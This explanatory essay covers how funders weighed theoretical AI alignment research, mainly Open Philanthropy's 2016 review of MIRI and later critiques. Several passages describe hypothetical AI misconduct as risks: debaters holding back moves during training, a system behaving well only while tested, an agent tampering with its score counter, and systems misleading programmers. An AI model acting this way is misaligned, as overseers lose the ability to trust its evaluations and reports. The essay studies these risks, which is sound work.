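# How funders have weighed the speculative payoffs of theoretical alignment research

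## What is theoretical alignment research, and why is it hard to judge as an investment?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Training can fail to achieve this in at least two ways. Developers may reward a measure that differs from what they wanted, or a system may do well in training and then pursue something else once its circumstances change. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call these failures reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Much of the work on them involves training and testing existing models. Theoretical alignment research is AI safety work that mainly produces definitions, theorems or conceptual analysis rather than experiments on current models.

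Theoretical alignment research is cheap by the standards of AI because mathematicians don't need a data centre. But a funder may wait years for an answer, and may then learn that the question did not matter.

### Three kinds of theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, began agent foundations, a research programme that studies idealised reasoning and goal-directed systems. Its starting point is a gap in the textbook theory of rational choice, which places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and never has to think about their own brain. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and could in principle know its own program.

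The five-and-ten problem shows what can then go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10. But let P be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", and suppose that P had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the 10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that much. Here Löb's theorem applies, a result in logic from 1955. Writing □P for "P is provable", it states:

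□(□P → P) → □P

If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So, given enough time, the agent finds its proof and takes the $5. Today's chatbots are not about to make this mistake, but the example shows that no one has a sound account of "what would happen if I acted otherwise" for a system that can predict itself.

Other theorists apply complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, and learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on some examples will do on others. They work mainly on scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI outputs that people cannot check unaided. In one such method, debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judges only the small point they end up disputing. In a dispute over a large piece of software, that point might be which version of a library is running. Debate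 has a known flaw called the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent knows there is an error but cannot find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to remove the advantage a dishonest debater gains from obfuscation. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each subclaim, but does not have to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden an error where neither of them can see it, she cannot reliably point to a mistake of Bob's, and she loses. The paper proves that an honest Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, wins on average against a dishonest Alice. The drawback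 is that an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct arguments that lack this property.

Complexity theory can also show the limits of oversight. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes a limit on provers who want to convince a checker while hiding their supporting evidence, and extends it to debate. The limit holds in an abstract model of computation whenever the honest opponent is efficient.

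Mathematical verification aims to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan of a British government programme, gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, but engineers can instead train a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which shows that the system will settle. Certificates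 are hard to find but much easier to check.

A developer would put results like these to work in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI researcher inside an AI company, trained by debate. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
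2. Systems that play this well are wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. Further training keeps that share small after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

A theorem about debate bears on claim 2 but does little to support the others. Claim 1 fails if the debaters hold back good moves during training, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to rule this out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also objects that alignment researchers treat a safety case mainly as a justification written after development, whereas safety-critical industries use it to manage hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, a theorem about a fixed design would carry less weight than theorists might hope.

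### Why ordinary grant evidence is weak here

A funder of medical research can send a proposal to established specialists and later look at the trial results. Agent foundations has few such specialists. After reviewing MIRI's work in 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that people clearly qualified to assess it were hard to find. Work in complexity theory is easier to review because many academics can check a proof. For example, an earlier draft by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability, and three of them found and repaired it. But checking a proof cannot show whether real arguments are stable in the required sense, and the protocol is of little use if they mostly are not. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists this among the questions it wants experimenters to test.

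It is less clear what an experimenter would do in agent foundations. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that experiments have almost no place in the field because powerful agents do not exist yet and current models do not show the behaviour in question. A commenter replied that researchers can test their ideas on people and AI models, and that there is no reason to trust a theory about anything stronger if it explains neither. This reply seems more convincing with each new model. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit without human help, a job that would take an engineer weeks, so at least one existing system can pursue a long goal. Altair's defenders can still point to Turing, who worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. But a funder reading applications may struggle to tell a future Turing from someone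 proving irrelevant theorems.

The benefits also depend on what future AI looks like. A theory of idealised reasoners is useful if advanced systems come to resemble them, and debate theory is useful if developers still train on human judgements. The research also has to arrive soon enough, which depends on how long it will be until AI transforms society (estimates of this are called timelines). These assumptions can fail quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency based part of its programme on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. About two years later, the agency judged the hypothesis false and cancelled a planned call for proposals.

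### Four factors and four defences

The expected payoff of a theoretical grant splits into four factors:

expected benefit = chance the problem matters × chance it is solved in time × chance the result is used × size of the benefit

Each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold. A problem matters if leaving it unsolved would be an obstacle to safe AI; for the five-and-ten problem, it is unclear whether any real system will make decisions in a way that exposes it to the error. "In time" means before developers build the systems concerned. Use depends on developers knowing about a result and having the resources to apply it, and UK AISI remarks that theoretical protocols are useless without efficient implementations. The size of the benefit is the harm averted beyond what other methods would have averted. Nobody has defensible numbers for these factors, but because they are multiplied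 together, if one is close to zero, even an excellent argument about another barely changes the expected benefit.

Some funders divide the question differently, into importance, neglectedness and tractability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes training placements at the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists write-ups of a project on these three criteria among the tasks. Tractability is close to the chance of a solution, importance covers much of the rest, and neglectedness concerns how much difference one more grant makes. No criterion separately covers the chance that anyone uses the result, which may be where theoretical work is most likely to fail.

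People who argue for funding theory mostly rely on one or more of four defences.

The option value defence is that a small investment in theory now keeps open an approach that may prove necessary. The argument doesn't depend on a high chance that the problem matters. If the funder's doubts turn out to be mistaken, it will already have trained people and partly developed ideas to draw on. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses similar reasoning when it invites "moonshots" because the institute is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed. However, the same argument would justify a small grant to nearly anything. Anyone who uses it should therefore explain why this approach is more likely to be needed than its rivals, and what evidence would lead the funder to increase funding or stop.

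According to the conceptual payoff defence, theory clarifies problems and ideas that other research then uses. This bears on the chance that the theory gets used, and a good definition can help people even if the question it came from stays open. *My research agenda in agent foundations* offers a possible example, since a way to tell whether a trained system is, or contains, an agent could help with safety tests on real systems. Insiders disagree about which concepts deserve the effort. Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, finds the title phrase too broad to support a research programme and wants theorists to pick confusions that bear on safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. A commenter answered that anomalies in the present theory are clues to a better general one, as they were in physics before Einstein. They disagree mainly about whether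 there is a neat general theory of agents with limited computing power. Wyeth sees no reason to expect one. If that is right, a funder should prefer the narrower problems.

The future guarantee defence is that only theory can supply strong assurances about systems more capable than people, which would be the largest benefit claimed for theoretical research. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports their case less than it seems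 to, because engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, while people want proofs about AI in advance because learning from its failures would be too dangerous. A guarantee is also only as reliable as its world model, which must cover every effect relevant to safety.

UK AISI thinks experiments on current models may be too weak and full verification too hard, so it has a more modest aim. It looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough data, time and capacity will produce a system with a stated property. These still allow a small rate of error, and UK AISI concedes that a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to make its errors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, so the idea has spread well beyond the people who first proposed it,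 though listing it doesn't commit anyone to funding it.

The last defence, diversity, is that a field benefits from funding approaches and people unlike the majority. It mainly concerns the chance of a solution in time, because new kinds of specialist can work in parallel on problems that the existing field would reach late or never. UK AISI's Alignment Project fund says it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. The defence also concerns relevance, since researchers who share assumptions tend to be wrong about the same things. But being unusual is not a merit in itself, and the defence doesn't help funders choose between two unusual proposals.

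### The funders, and what counts as evidence of their reasons

Six funders supply most of the evidence on which of these defences worked:

- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a large American philanthropic funder that spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals.
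- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes chiefly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, through its S-process, which turns evaluators' estimates of marginal value into grant sizes.
- ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million.
- UK AISI's Alignment Project has over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists; *The Alignment Project*, the official grants notice, gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project.
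- CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supports some theoretical projects, among them one on the statistics of correcting a model's misbehaviour after deployment.

A funder's published reasons are the most direct evidence that a defence of the research persuaded it, but they include only what the funder chose to say, and sometimes the people who investigated the grant didn't write them. Open Philanthropy notes that the investigators of its 2016 MIRI grant reviewed the public explanation but did not write it. Selection criteria show what a funder wanted before it knew who would apply, but it is easy to read too much into them. UK AISI warns in *Our priority research areas* that some topics have more detail largely because the institute and its collaborators had worked on them, and that readers should not take this as a ranking.

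The size of a grant shows how much money a funder would commit for its reasons, but it also reflects what the applicant asked for and what other donors had already given. Part of a grant may also be unrelated to theory. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded MIRI partly because of the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. A renewal is better evidence than a first grant if the funder has looked at results in between. Refusals may be the most informative evidence, though funders seldom publish them. When a funder accepts a defence of the research but turns down the larger request, it shows the limit of how much funding it thought the defence justified.

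A funder's stated reasons can therefore differ from what its pattern of grants suggests, and the pattern alone usually fits several explanations. A small grant to a lone theorist might reflect option value, diversity, or simply a good opinion of the person. If the funder published no reasons, readers can only guess at its motive.

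## What did Open Philanthropy find when it reviewed MIRI's research in 2016?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on the forum LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI a year later. The institute wanted a theory for building a very powerful AI whose goals would be compatible with human goals. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 leading experts had checked such a design, switching it on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He also rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify donating even if the institute had only a tiny chance of being right.

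By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas. MIRI had turned to full-time technical research, and Open Philanthropy had to decide whether that research deserved funding.

### How the review worked

MIRI put forward five papers or results from the previous 18 months. All were in highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for the search for a theory of how an AI could reason and decide reliably. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what one more hire might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have helped to write, since he was one of its advisors.

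The other three technical advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers. Two of the four advisors read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, the advisors met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

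*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Beckstead explained that the outsiders would judge whether the results were new, hard to obtain and helpful for understanding reasoning. Only the advisors would judge whether the results reduced the risk from AI.

The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside review. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews of a presentation they had heard.

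### What the papers tried to do

One paper was about self-reference. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and each new version must do the same for its successor. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently strong consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addresses this problem in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. The program starts by assuming that several extremely large sets exist. If it assumes n + 1 of them, it can trust whatever its successor proves by assuming n. Each update uses up one assumption, so the number assumed at the start limits how many updates the program can make. One test problem was an operating system that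 may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

The other four concerned logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that one could work out with enough computing time. Nobody can calculate the 10^100th digit of π, and a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the trouble to one of its basic rules:

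if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The theory therefore can't describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done the calculation yet.

Two of the papers each solved part of this problem, as MIRI explained in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016). *Inductive Coherence* gives a method that learns to respect logical relations. For example, it eventually gives pairs of claims like "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to no more than 1, before anyone has run the program. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives a method that learns frequencies, such as how often a 7 appears among the digits of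 π. Neither method helped with the other's task, and MIRI found the two hard to reconcile. A third paper, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, took a different approach.

Logical induction does both jobs with one rule. It treats every mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and it treats the reasoner's probabilities as the prices at which the reasoner will buy or sell. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for later and later digits, a trader can sell it one share on each digit. For every ten shares, the trader takes in $2 and pays out about $1, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices never let a trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Its price for a 7 must therefore settle near 10 cents, assuming that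 there is no quick way to predict the digits. The same rule covers the odd and even numbers. If the two prices kept adding up to clearly more than $1, a trader could sell both shares each time and keep the difference, since at most one of them pays out.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. A commenter on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a short account for mathematicians, outlined how. The program simulates all the efficient traders and combines them into one large trading firm, which can exploit any prices that one of its members could. The traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, with no sudden switch from buying to selling at, say, 60 cents. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, then guarantees that there is a set of prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. The program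 finds those prices and uses them as its probabilities.

The logical induction algorithm is a neat construction, though Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power wastefully, cannot select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that mostly concern the very long run. MIRI announced the finished work in *New paper* (2016) on 12 September, less than a week after announcing Open Philanthropy's grant.

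### Was the research relevant?

The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and developers still build the leading systems with deep learning, so that condition matters more now than it did then.

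The opinions in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) are more varied than that summary suggests. One advisor rated the self-reference paper "fairly typical", about as promising as other AI safety proposals of the time, because most of those were speculative too. Another thought it less promising than usual because future systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. The advisor who read *Inductive Coherence* objected to guarantees about what a reasoner will do eventually, since a real system thinks for a while and then acts. The paper's standard would let the system be certain of something unproved in the meantime, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake.

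Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that the aim was to fill basic gaps in what is understood about good reasoning, using the simplest models available. He suspected the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Dewey addressed that question in an essay the following year.

Christiano was the most optimistic of the four advisors and had thought about these topics for the longest. Open Philanthropy thought this optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, which was one reason it distrusted its own verdict. It may have been right, but people who spend years on a subject usually found it promising to begin with, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. The optimism of one well-informed advisor justifies some doubt about the majority view but is hardly enough to reverse it.

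### How much progress had MIRI made?

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the self-reference paper. That paper's outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year.

The paper on delays did worst. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other thought it would take a junior professor or postdoc a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. This reviewer also said the proofs had too many problems for anyone to rely on the results yet. On *Inductive Coherence*, one outside reviewer complained that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and that someone who stopped it early couldn't tell how good its current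 estimate was. The same reviewer was "quite enthusiastic" about the general area, but not about the problems MIRI had picked within it.

Asked to assess the research as a whole, Open Philanthropy's advisors judged it to be roughly what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years. They thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. The comparison is harsh for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covers only the five items reviewed. MIRI had produced other work, and the selection favoured work by people who had joined recently.

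### Why give $500,000?

MIRI could have used about $1.5 million a year, which would have closed much of its funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy would probably have committed to two years at that level if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, but it declined, mainly because it had doubts about the research. It still thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and it chose $500,000 as the most accurate signal of its attitude. This was close to what it expected to offer strong academics in the field, though not the very strongest. MIRI expected to raise $1.6–2 million from other sources that year, and MIRI (2016) described the award as its largest grant to date.

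The first reason Open Philanthropy gave for the grant was doubt about its own judgement. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and few people were qualified to assess its research. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, especially as traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. This is the option value defence. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but not to keep renewing it for more than two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

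Open Philanthropy also wanted a diversity of views in the field, which was a reason to support MIRI more for its pessimism than for its mathematics. It believed the field needed some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and was pessimistic about finding safety measures that would work in general.

Open Philanthropy argued that the grant would increase the supply of careful technical people working on safe AI without drawing them away from the top AI labs, which it considered better places for them than MIRI. It shared with its advisors the intuition that safety research goes best alongside cutting-edge work on AI itself.

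Open Philanthropy also considered MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since 2001 and had helped to launch two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI should receive something in recognition of its early work on alignment. This was the closest Open Philanthropy came to the conceptual payoff defence, but the payoff came from MIRI's early writing, not from the theorems under review.

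The last reason was to pay MIRI for taking part in the review. Its senior staff had put in several times as much effort as charities usually do when GiveWell gives them "participation grants". Open Philanthropy said that this alone would not justify the full amount.

In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning, and Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate this work more highly than agent foundations. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem of AI safety.

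Only the first of Open Philanthropy's five reasons requires the theory to have a real chance of being valuable. None of them is that the theory could someday provide guarantees about AI systems, and even MIRI did not press the claim that it would lead to proofs about finished systems. Soares agreed when an advisor wrote that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He valued principled theory because it could make a system's reasoning understandable.

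### What can bad reviews show if everyone expected them?

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked MIRI to forecast the reviews. Soares sent percentages, with the warning that he had not thought about them very hard. For the outside reviewers they were as follows:

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexcited |
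| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative, with objections to the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Open Philanthropy reported very mixed reviews overall |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Afterwards MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said the reviews mostly matched its forecast. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the two weaker papers had been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares had counted those two papers as a single result. He thought neither was compelling alone, and that the interesting discovery was that two such simple methods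 would not fit together.

If MIRI's account of outside reviewers was right, their reviews were weak evidence of the research's value. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the research is 50% likely to be valuable. Suppose also that reviewers would rate worthless research below "good" 95% of the time and valuable research below "good" 80% of the time, the chance Soares gave for *Inductive Coherence*. After such a rating, the reader's estimate should drop only to about 46%. If valuable research were rated below "good" only 30% of the time, the estimate should drop to 24%. The 95% and the 30% are invented, but the example shows why a prediction made in advance counts for more than the same excuse offered later.

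The forecast is only a partial defence of MIRI, however. Its least technical prediction, that most reviews would be lukewarm or worse, was largely right, but it did badly at predicting which paper would do best. The self-reference paper, given a 10% chance of a "good", got the warmest outside review, so a specialist without a long acquaintance with MIRI could recognise its good work. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one of them did, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

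In at least one exchange, though, the outside reviewer seems to have missed the point. Soares had predicted complaints that the paper on delays ignored obvious simplifications, and the reviewer made one by asking why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to the forecasters who have done best so far. The paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. A single coin toss settles every outcome in a batch, each batch is larger than the last, and the results arrive only when the batch is over. After a very large batch of heads, the forecaster who always says "heads" looks highly accurate, so the standard method follows that forecaster, although the right forecast for the next batch is still 50%.

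Too little discussion with MIRI may account for a professor's lukewarm report, but it is harder to explain Open Philanthropy's doubts that way. Dewey spent 100 hours on his review and had many conversations with MIRI's staff, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after what it called a great deal of effort. Either the case for the research was weak or MIRI could not yet explain it to a sympathetic listener, and a funder has trouble telling which.

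The outside reviewers' questions also suited some kinds of theory better than others. The reviewers had to estimate how long someone else would need to derive similar results, which measures how hard a question is to answer but not how hard it was to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had written before the review that progress in the field would mainly look like conceptual clarity, and that the best ideas would seem so simple that a reviewer would think "I could have thought of that". This is a fair description of some good theory, but it also fits a lot of trivial theory, so anyone who accepts it needs another test, such as whether other researchers go on to use the ideas.

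Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the review, apart from the long conversations it was already having. It planned a deeper reassessment two years later, when it would probably want a stronger and more easily checked case for the research's relevance, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It later gave MIRI more money. But it made its 2016 decision before any outside expert had assessed logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

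## Does safe AI need a theory of reasoning first, and how did reviewers answer?

MIRI's case for highly reliable agent design rests on the idea that people should know how to do a task in principle before they trust a machine with it. Nate Soares defended this idea in an essay that MIRI (2015) published the year before Open Philanthropy's review. Dewey responded in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 10% chance of helping significantly, but he still wanted someone to fund it.

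### Why MIRI wanted theory first

MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were much easier, say with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It kept those that mathematicians could work on now, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers already know how such a computer could do well at any task that provides a score. It would list every program up to some length and treat each as a guess about how the world works. It would then discard the guesses that conflict with its observations, give simpler ones more weight, and take the actions with the highest predicted score. This is roughly AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

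Diamond is a harder goal because the machine doesn't receive a score for it. If the programmers add a device that counts diamonds and reports a number, the plan with the highest score is probably to tamper with the device. To pursue diamond itself, the machine would have to find the carbon atoms in each of its guesses about the world, but those guesses are arbitrary programs with nothing labelled. It would also have to keep track of diamond as its physics improved from a model of atoms to one of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size, so faster hardware would not solve the problem.

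Soares also gave an example of why testing might not be enough. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that human designers rely on. Anyone who tested the method in a simulation without radio waves would have missed this. Soares argued that designers of a system smarter than people need both test results and an understanding of how the system searches for solutions.

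MIRI's technical agenda named three challenges and gave the most space to reliable agents because that challenge raised the most questions researchers could already work on. The aim was a design that could be aligned with at least some goal and would behave as intended in situations its programmers had never imagined.

According to Soares, this kind of preparation had worked before. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by tracing every possible continuation and working backwards from the results. No real computer could finish that calculation, but Deep Blue used the same basic ideas when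 it beat the world champion almost half a century later. Someone with only Poe's understanding would not have known where to start. Soares made similar points about Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation, and about Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes.

These examples show that theory can help before the machines exist, but not that engineers would have failed without it. Soares himself thought neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without a formal theory of probability, though he expected them to struggle to make their systems highly reliable. Chess also had fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, so Shannon knew what a solution would look like. Kolmogorov's case is closer to MIRI's, because part of his work was to define the problem.

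In a reply to readers of the essay *MIRI's Approach*, Soares wrote that MIRI could not expect exact solutions and that he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling.

### Dewey's version of the argument

Open Philanthropy drafted more detailed cases for MIRI's theory, but Dewey thought they neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded him, so he fell back on a simpler argument:

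1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

Soares called this a decent summary but softened the claim about minor mistakes, saying that some choices that look small early on make the eventual system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He did not think an AI's code had to be free of bugs. He thought the most likely failures were that a careful team would get stuck before it built advanced AI, or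 would see plainly that its system was misaligned and have no time to fix it. So the theory would save time for a team that had noticed an error, as well as preventing errors that nobody notices.

Dewey asked which failures a particular piece of the theory would prevent. MIRI replied that there was usually no one-to-one link. It said it studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world must cope with facts it has not had time to work out. Understanding that reasoning should help with many failures, including systems misleading their programmers. This is a reasonable answer for basic science, but it gives a funder no specific prediction to check.

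Dewey agreed with more of the argument than his 10% suggests. He thought the existing formal theories were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of it that justified confidence. He doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description. He gave these estimates, with a warning that parts of the essay were very likely mistaken:

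| Question | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the theory apply to early advanced AI systems? | About 25% |
| Would a mature theory significantly help if researchers did little other alignment work? | About 20% |
| Is other research, especially on learning to reason from people, more promising? | About 75% |
| Would a mature theory significantly help, given that other research? | About 10% |

Dewey's last figure, 10%, leaves some room for the theory to help alongside other promising research. If there were a 75% chance that other research would make the theory worthless, the 20% would fall to 5% instead of 10%. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful, and thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

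### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI was very close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, and it did not seem to have been useful for real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired their work. He also suspected that the theory's concepts would not fit real systems. A neural network that predicts its next input can be described as an approximation of an ideal predictor, but that description may not help anyone find out how the network fails. An approximation simple enough to compute might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Much of his remaining 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

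Soares largely conceded the point about AIXI. He thought AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He offered Bayesian probability as a better precedent, because researchers use the theory to justify and understand practical methods even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

Another commenter questioned whether the description had to be complete. When several processes in a program share data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it". The logic doesn't describe the program's speed or appearance, but it makes these errors easier to avoid. The example answers Dewey's objection to complete axioms fairly well. It is less reassuring about neural networks, because programmers write the processes in a program,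 but nobody writes the reasoning inside a trained network.

Few AI researchers had become advocates of the theory, and Dewey also counted this against it. MIRI's distance from academia could explain some of this, but researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility, which concerns whether a system lets people correct it. Dewey gave the most weight to the doubts of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. He admitted that MIRI's decision theory was an awkward comparison, because he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy even though it too had won few advocates among philosophers. But that view came mostly from a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work.

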